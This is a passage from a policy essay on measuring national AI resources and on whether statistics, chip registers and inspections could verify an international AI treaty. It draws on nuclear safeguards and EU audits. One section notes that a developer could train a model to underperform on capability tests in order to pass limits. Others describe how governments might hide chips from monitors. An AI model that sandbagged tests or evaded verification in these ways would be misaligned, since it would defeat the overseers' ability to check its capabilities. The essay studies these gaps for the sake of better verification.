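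Because China is absent, OECD experts could also easily write a questionnaire that Chinese data centres can't answer from the records they keep. Chinese statisticians know what those records are. China does take part in the work of the UN Statistical Commission and the ITU, so a definition drafted at the OECD would be more likely to be adopted if Chinese statisticians could test and change it in those two bodies before it became final. That would be slower, and the United States might object to some of the changes.

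The problem is different in poorer countries, most of which host few advanced chips and have no institute that can test a frontier model. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network, and Latin America has no members. Statistical offices in poorer countries also have little power to make a foreign cloud company disclose how many local customers it has.

Manipulation and weak statistical capacity can look alike. If a country publishes no AI incidents, its government may be suppressing reports, or nobody may be collecting them. The same ambiguity complicates research on GDP. *Illuminating Economic Growth* (Hu and Yao 2019), an IMF working paper, allows the error in a country's official GDP per person to depend on its statistical capacity. Martinez found that differences in capacity didn't explain the gap between autocracies and democracies, but there will be no comparable research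 on AI statistics for years.

International banking statistics suggest a partial solution. Central banks in the main financial centres ask their banks how much they have lent to borrowers in each country, and the Bank for International Settlements combines the answers. It therefore has figures on borrowers in more than 200 countries and territories, although only about 50 of them collect the data. Cloud companies could similarly report rented computing power and AI use by the customer's country. Most of the work would fall on the governments of the few countries where large providers are based, and a poorer country would get a figure that its own statistical office couldn't have produced. That country would still have to trust foreign companies and governments, so it should at least be able to see the method and challenge the result.

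### Audit powers and fines

Before the Greek crisis, Eurostat had to rely largely on cooperation. The European Commission admitted that the rules assumed good faith and that "deliberate misreporting or fraud is not foreseen in the regulation". Eurostat had almost no power over bodies outside the statistical system, such as the ministries that supplied it with data. The Commission had asked for stronger powers in 2005, but member states granted less than it wanted, according to a later proposal published by EUR-Lex.

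They agreed in July 2010. Under the amended version of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 479/2009* (2009), Eurostat can examine the accounts of all government bodies, including local authorities and social security funds, during what the regulation calls a methodological visit. It can make such visits only if there are significant risks or problems with the data. The regulation gives several examples:

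- large, frequent revisions without a clear explanation
- missing information, or an unexplained change of method that alters the figures
- unresolved disputes that have led Eurostat to publish reservations twice in a row
- persistent, unexplained gaps between the deficit and the change in debt

The last of these is a balancing check. If a government reports a deficit of €8 billion and its debt rises by €20 billion, it must have borrowed €12 billion for something else, such as buying shares in a bank. If it can't say what the €12 billion was for, it may have hidden some spending. Greece sent revised data in November 2010 after a methodological visit, according to the European Parliament.

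A 2011 law also lets the EU fine governments that misreport figures intentionally or through serious negligence. In July 2015 the Council of the European Union imposed the first such fine, €18.93 million, on Spain over false deficit data from the region of Valencia. Spain had under-reported its deficit by about $2 billion, and national auditors had warned about Valencia's figures for years, according to Courthouse News. The fine was about 1% of the unreported amount. In 2018 Austria received the second fine, of about €26 million, because officials in Salzburg had been seriously negligent in checking debt figures, according to ANSA's *EU* (2018). The investigation had opened two years earlier. Penalties this small and slow probably deter misreporting less than knowing that outsiders can inspect the accounts.

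The EU could copy the audit model for AI fairly easily, because it already has a court, a statistical office and laws that bind its members. Eurostat could visit a country that repeatedly revised its count of chips, or whose reported stock didn't match its recorded purchases. Its present right of access covers government accounts, but private companies own most AI chips. Auditors who could visit only the national statistical office would find arithmetic errors but not a server hall that a company had failed to report. The EU would therefore need new rules that let auditors check a sample of company returns against invoices and electricity bills, with the same duty of confidentiality as the national office.

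The IMF could censure Argentina for supplying inaccurate data because IMF members have a treaty obligation to report accurately and may one day need its loans. No international organisation could do the same over AI chips, because nobody has promised to give one an accurate count.

### Dissemination standards

The IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) is much less intrusive. The IMF created it in 1996 after a crisis in Mexico in which investors learned too late how far the country's foreign reserves had fallen. Countries join voluntarily and commit to publish certain economic data on a fixed schedule, announce release dates in advance, describe their methods and disclose which officials see the figures early. The IMF monitors whether they do this but doesn't certify that the figures are accurate.

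In his 2018 draft, Martinez found no sign that autocracies in the SDDS exaggerated more than democracies did. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because joining is voluntary and a government with something to hide can stay out. The standard doesn't guarantee honesty, since Argentina and Greece had both joined years before their scandals.

A dissemination standard would be the easiest of these tools to copy for AI, and the UN Statistical Commission would be the natural body to adopt it. The Commission could do this before countries agree on every definition. A country could commit to publishing its count of AI chips each June, along with the chip models covered, the share of large operators that replied and the names of the offices that saw the total beforehand. If a minister then delayed an embarrassing figure until after an election, people would notice the missed date.

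Governments accepted the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard partly because they wanted to borrow from international investors. The weak point of a similar standard for AI is that no comparable reward for joining exists yet. Exporting countries could offer members simpler chip licences, but this would give members a strong reason to falsify the data that earned them the licences. Development banks that lend for data centres might be better placed to reward members, because they have to check a borrower's plans anyway.

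### The G20 Data Gaps Initiative

The financial crisis of 2008 showed that regulators didn't know how much large banks owed each other. In 2009 the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, began the Data Gaps Initiative for the G20 group of large economies. They drew up 20 recommendations, gave the work to existing organisations and reported regularly on which countries had made progress. The initiative can't punish countries, so it depends on governments wanting to avoid embarrassment and on finance ministers' interest in the results.

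The common reporting template for the world's largest banks may be a useful model for AI statistics. National supervisors collect the data from their own countries' banks, and a hub at the Bank for International Settlements combines them under strict rules about who may see what. The market for AI computing also has a few very large companies operating in many countries. A template for perhaps twenty of them would cover most of the world's capacity.

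The G20 includes the United States, China and India, along with Brazil and South Africa, which makes it a better forum than the OECD. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to share records on individual companies with the other. They might agree to share totals by chip type and region, which would still be better than anything that exists now. The initiative could also start with exposure, such as the number of people and firms using AI, since those figures reveal much less about military strength. Capability tests would be a poor fit for the G20, because finance ministries and central banks have no particular skill in judging them.

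### Independent estimates

Argentina's government could fine local economists, but it couldn't stop the economist Alberto Cavallo, who was abroad, from collecting prices on supermarkets' websites. His data showed that the official inflation figures were far too low. The government still didn't correct its index for years, but his estimates gave others an alternative in the meantime. Martinez cites evidence that Argentine households learned to interpret the official figures in a sophisticated way.

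Epoch AI already plays a similar role for computing capacity. Its work needs no treaty, and governments could make it much more useful by releasing detailed customs data. But its independence is limited because it relies on figures published by Nvidia and the cloud companies. If they stopped publishing them, its estimates would get much worse. Satellite images of data centres would still show new buildings and cooling equipment, but not which chips were inside.

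Independent organisations have interests too. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. Epoch had held back some problems to check whether OpenAI's models did unusually well on the ones the company had seen. Official bodies that rely on outside estimates should ask who paid for them and who saw the data first. Using two or three estimates with different funders and sources would be safer.

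## Could such statistics verify an international agreement?

Official statistics could not verify an agreement on their own, because they describe a whole country or industry, while verification has to establish what one party did, often at one site. Some of the methods that make a total more accurate would also help to hide a violation.

An accurate total doesn't show whether each operator has complied with an agreement. If a statistical office asks 50 data-centre operators how many AI chips they have and 49 reply, it can estimate the missing answer from similar companies, and its total will probably be close to the truth. An inspector would instead go straight to the company that didn't reply. If one operator mistakenly reports 5,000 chips too many and another hides 5,000, the total is exactly right even though the second operator has broken the rules.

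Because companies' statistical returns are confidential, a treaty would need separate declarations that inspectors are allowed to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the treaty could also make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have checked declarations of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines the central quantity in its safeguards glossary:

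material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the amount the operator should have according to its records. The closing inventory is the amount the operator measures, which inspectors verify independently. For example, if a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, its records should show 520 kg. If the operator measures 517 kg at the end of the year, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

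Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies are items, so inspectors can count them, and the amount unaccounted for should be zero. Any other result means somebody made a mistake or took something. Powders and liquids are bulk material, which the operator has to weigh and sample. Every measurement has an error, so the records and the measured inventory almost never agree exactly, and sometimes a plant seems to have gained material.

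The IAEA compares these errors with a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. At a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% in the balance. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not detect the loss of 8 kg from the annual balance alone, so they also use seals and cameras, and at some plants they draw up balances much more often.

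Good accounts also leave out material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA began to develop stronger measures in 1993, and these led in 1997 to a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A country must now have this additional agreement in force before the IAEA will conclude that all of its nuclear material is in peaceful use. Even then, the conclusion rests on finding no signs of undeclared material or activities, which does not prove that there are none.

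### The same balance for chips

For AI chips in one country, the equation becomes:

chips unaccounted for = (opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements) − closing stock

Chips are individual items, so in principle every one should be accounted for. But the existing statistics treat them more like bulk material. Epoch AI's January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents is an estimate from sales, and nobody has counted the chips in the world's data centres to compare with it.

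A 5% error in a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents is 750,000. Epoch AI's estimates are less accurate than that for most chips. It estimates that chips last three to six years, and that uncertainty alone could produce an error this large. If the total sold had grown 2.6-fold every year, about 850,000 of the 15 million would be more than three years old, but only about 50,000 would be more than six. The number still in service could therefore differ by about 800,000 depending on how long chips last.

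How much an error of 750,000 matters depends on what a treaty limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers an unusually detailed draft. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans because it fears that such AI would cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. It also requires any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

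| Quantity | H100-equivalents | How many fit into an error of 750,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known data centre in June 2025 | 300,000 | 2.5 |
| Site that intelligence services could probably find | 10,000 | 75 |
| Largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored | 16 | About 47,000 |

The figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the record doubles about every seven months. The estimate of what intelligence services could find is from Scher and colleagues.

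Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, 750,000 H100s could perform nearly 6,000 times as many operations in three months. A much looser treaty would not solve the problem either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run might use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. If a treaty banned only runs of that size, 750,000 H100s could still do in ten months the calculations that such a run would do in three.

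The error has grown with the stock. If the world now has about 40 million H100-equivalents, a 5% error is 2 million, probably more than any single site contains. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, one of the two largest sites, at about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, but Epoch AI gives 1,246 megawatts elsewhere. If the site contained only Nvidia's GB200 chips, these figures would imply 1.1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One page may be more recent, but the two figures for one of the world's best-known data centres differ by more than 20,000 times the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

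Statistics are also too slow. The IAEA plans its inspections partly around how quickly a government could turn nuclear material into bomb components, from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. Under the draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. Even a perfect annual count of chips would show a violation only long after it had happened.

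### From an estimate to a register

Serial numbers would let inspectors account for chips individually. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to declare all its covered clusters. The declaration would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The country would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so the count would not depend on estimates of how long chips last.

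Suppose the manufacturers have sold 100,000 chips. The registers contain 99,200 of their serial numbers and the destruction certificates another 300. Each of the remaining 500 numbers belongs to a chip with a last known buyer, and an inspector can ask that buyer where the chip is. An estimate with a 5% error could be off by 5,000 chips in either direction, so it couldn't show whether any were missing. A serial number that appears in two countries' registers would be just as useful, because at least one entry must be wrong.

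Inspectors would still have to check that the chips in the register exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that they look for a random sample of them. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 500 are absent, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 16 are absent, the inspector has to check about 1,700 for the same chance. Sampling therefore takes much less work if the aim is to detect thousands of missing chips rather than dozens.

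A label also does not prove which chip it is attached to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions that tiny physical differences between chips might serve as fingerprints, but that the method needs more research.

Even a perfect register would show only where the chips are. A data-centre operator could switch the same 10,000 chips from answering customers' questions to training a banned model without changing their serial numbers or location. Nuclear accounting has less of this problem, because a government would have to move material to divert it from a reactor to a weapon.

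### What the verification studies propose

Scher and colleagues propose requiring developers to report every training run of more than 10²² operations before it starts, together with the code and data, so that inspectors know what declared chips are doing. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in writing. They could also use cameras, power meters and reruns of declared work. The IAEA already has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, so continuous monitoring on a large scale has a precedent.

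Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declarations are true and the declared uses are permitted, and checking that nothing is undeclared. They describe six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each would provide some assurance on its own, so a government that defeated one might still be caught by another.

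The sensors would allow a second kind of balance, which counts calculations. The operator declares every job it ran, and inspectors check the declarations by rerunning parts of these jobs on computers that both sides trust. The power readings indicate roughly how much computing the site did in total. If the declared jobs account for all of it, none of it went to a secret training run.

This balance has a measurement error too. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at half their 8-bit peak perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If 5% of these remained unexplained, the gap would be 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four times the draft's limit for a training run but well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The same meters could therefore be accurate enough to verify a treaty limit set at the EU's threshold, but not the limit in the draft.

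The studies agree that physical inspections need no new technology, although governments may not accept them. On other methods, their assessments differ:

| Method | More optimistic view | More cautious view |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Ready in under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | Still needs engineering work (Ansari) |
| Chips that report their own location | A software version is near-term (Ansari) | A secure version is at least two years away (Scher and Thiergart) |
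| Power measurement | Usable now for coarse detection (Ansari) | Unsolved technical problems (Baker and colleagues) |
| Monitoring hardware in or beside the chip | An add-on for existing chips could take under two years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) | Built-in metering needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Likely to be effective (Scher and Thiergart) | Ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work (Baker and colleagues) |

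Some of these differences arise because the studies assess different tasks. A power meter can show that a building contains a lot of computing equipment, and Ansari rates this method as usable now. Baker and colleagues want to add up everything the equipment did, which is much harder. Ansari also notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Without one, a treaty body couldn't know how many of its accusations would be wrong.

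The studies also make different assumptions about how hard the monitored party would try to cheat. Software can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, which could work well with a cooperative company. But Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on deception, and they doubt that existing chips protect their secret keys well enough for anybody to trust the replies.

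Researchers disagree more deeply about how small a violation inspectors have to catch. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and colleagues consider rules for as few as 16 H100s, partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. They estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, close to the level at which their draft's monitoring begins. Their draft therefore also bans some AI research. Chip counts wouldn't help verify that ban, so inspectors would have to use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

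Scher and colleagues admit that their limit would be hard to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic a year earlier. They thought searching for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered, and otherwise preferred to track each chip from the factory.

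Tracking chips also seems the safer choice if developers learn to train large models across many small sites. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear whether models trained this way can match the best ones. If they can, a list of large data centres will become less useful, but a register of chips will still show how much computing power each country has.

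Ansari finds that the methods a treaty needs most are also the least mature, and that developing them may take as long as chip production stays concentrated in a few companies. But Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often let inspectors in instead of relying on technology. If they are right, an early treaty could work, but it would depend much more on people than on chip technology.

### Limits on capabilities or incidents

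Scher and colleagues would prefer a treaty that limits what models can do instead of how much computing their developers use, because the danger comes from a model's capabilities. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors would discover a violation only after the forbidden model existed.

Test scores also provide better evidence of a violation than of compliance. If a model scores 60% on a hacking test and the treaty allows 40%, it has exceeded the limit. A score of 30% could mean that the model is weak, that the evaluator used poor prompts, or that the developer trained it to do badly on the test. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but a party that wants to pass this test has an incentive to make the model look weak. An inspector would also need to know that the tested model is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest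 running the test inside secure hardware that confirms the model's identity without revealing its weights, though they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped government.

Requiring tests seems more practical than limiting scores. For example, a treaty could require developers to test, before releasing a model widely, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. Baker and colleagues use a similar rule as an example. Inspectors could verify that the developer ran the agreed test on the right model and reported the true result, even if experts disagreed about what the result meant.

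Incident counts would be a much worse basis for a limit. If a treaty allowed each country ten serious incidents a year, the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking for them, and a country that reported thoroughly would seem less compliant than a secretive one. A treaty could instead require governments to notify each other of particular events, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's computer systems. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents similarly requires governments to notify countries that radioactive material might reach. Victims could then use their records to show that a government had failed to report an incident, and a serious incident could be a reason for an inspection.

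### Old chips, rented chips and unreleased models

A register that covered only new chips would be much easier to set up, because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. However, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. This seems right, and it answers those who say that covering new chips would be enough because they will soon greatly outnumber the old ones. If 750,000 chips stay outside the register, they can train the same models whether the total stock is 15 million (of which they are 5%) or 40 million (less than 2%).

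The old chips will be hard to find. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. This is impressive for a public list, but it doesn't show where the other 56% is. Some of those chips are in large company data centres that governments can easily identify. Others are in small clusters, or were smuggled and have few reliable records. Governments could require owners to report their chips and could check sales records, but expecting them to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s in 120 days seems very optimistic.

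Because chips can be rented, a register of owners also doesn't show who is using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous number of chips, but outsiders don't know how many of them DeepMind gets. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty limited each developer to 1.5 million, nobody could tell from such an estimate whether DeepMind had complied.

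Inspectors could check a data centre's rental records if its country had joined the treaty. Under the draft, a company from outside the treaty could still rent chips in a member country, but inspectors would monitor what it did with them. They would have no access if a company from a member country rented chips in a country that had not joined. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join and would stop members from selling chips to non-members.

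Public capability tests miss models that developers keep to themselves. Advance reports of training runs would reveal these models to inspectors, but only if the training started after the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above their draft treaty's limit in mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. They accept that governments can't take these models back. Their draft limits further training of them to 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. Inspectors would need a list of the old models to apply this rule, and any public list would omit models that their developers had never announced.

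### What rough figures can still do

Negotiators would need figures before inspections began. If a treaty froze every country's stock of chips, each government would have a reason to exaggerate its opening declaration. A country with 500,000 chips that declared 600,000 could later add 100,000 without appearing to break the freeze. An independent estimate of 500,000, plus or minus 10%, would be enough to challenge the declaration.

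Rough figures can expose a declaration that is far too low. Suppose customs and sales records suggest that a country has between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips, but its government declares 600,000. The gap justifies asking for an explanation, and then for access to the largest importers, even though the records don't show the true number or where the missing chips are. But the same records couldn't confirm a declaration of 900,000, because the country could have another 300,000 chips and still be within the estimated range.

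Public estimates could also help inspectors decide which data centres to visit first. Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty might first cover data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, within perhaps ten days, and then those with more than 10,000 over the following month. Researchers have already located many of the largest sites from satellite images and company announcements. Inspectors could begin with those while governments searched for the smaller ones. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a slow start gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

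Governments could begin some of this without a treaty. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of shared AI risks the two countries can cooperate on. A modest first step would be to copy the IAEA, which matches each shipment of nuclear material with a receipt at the other end, tells governments the results twice a year and asks about shipments that don't match. If chip exporters and importers did the same, an unexplained gap of 20,000 chips at one importer would be a good reason for a visit, though far too small to notice in an estimate of the world's stock.
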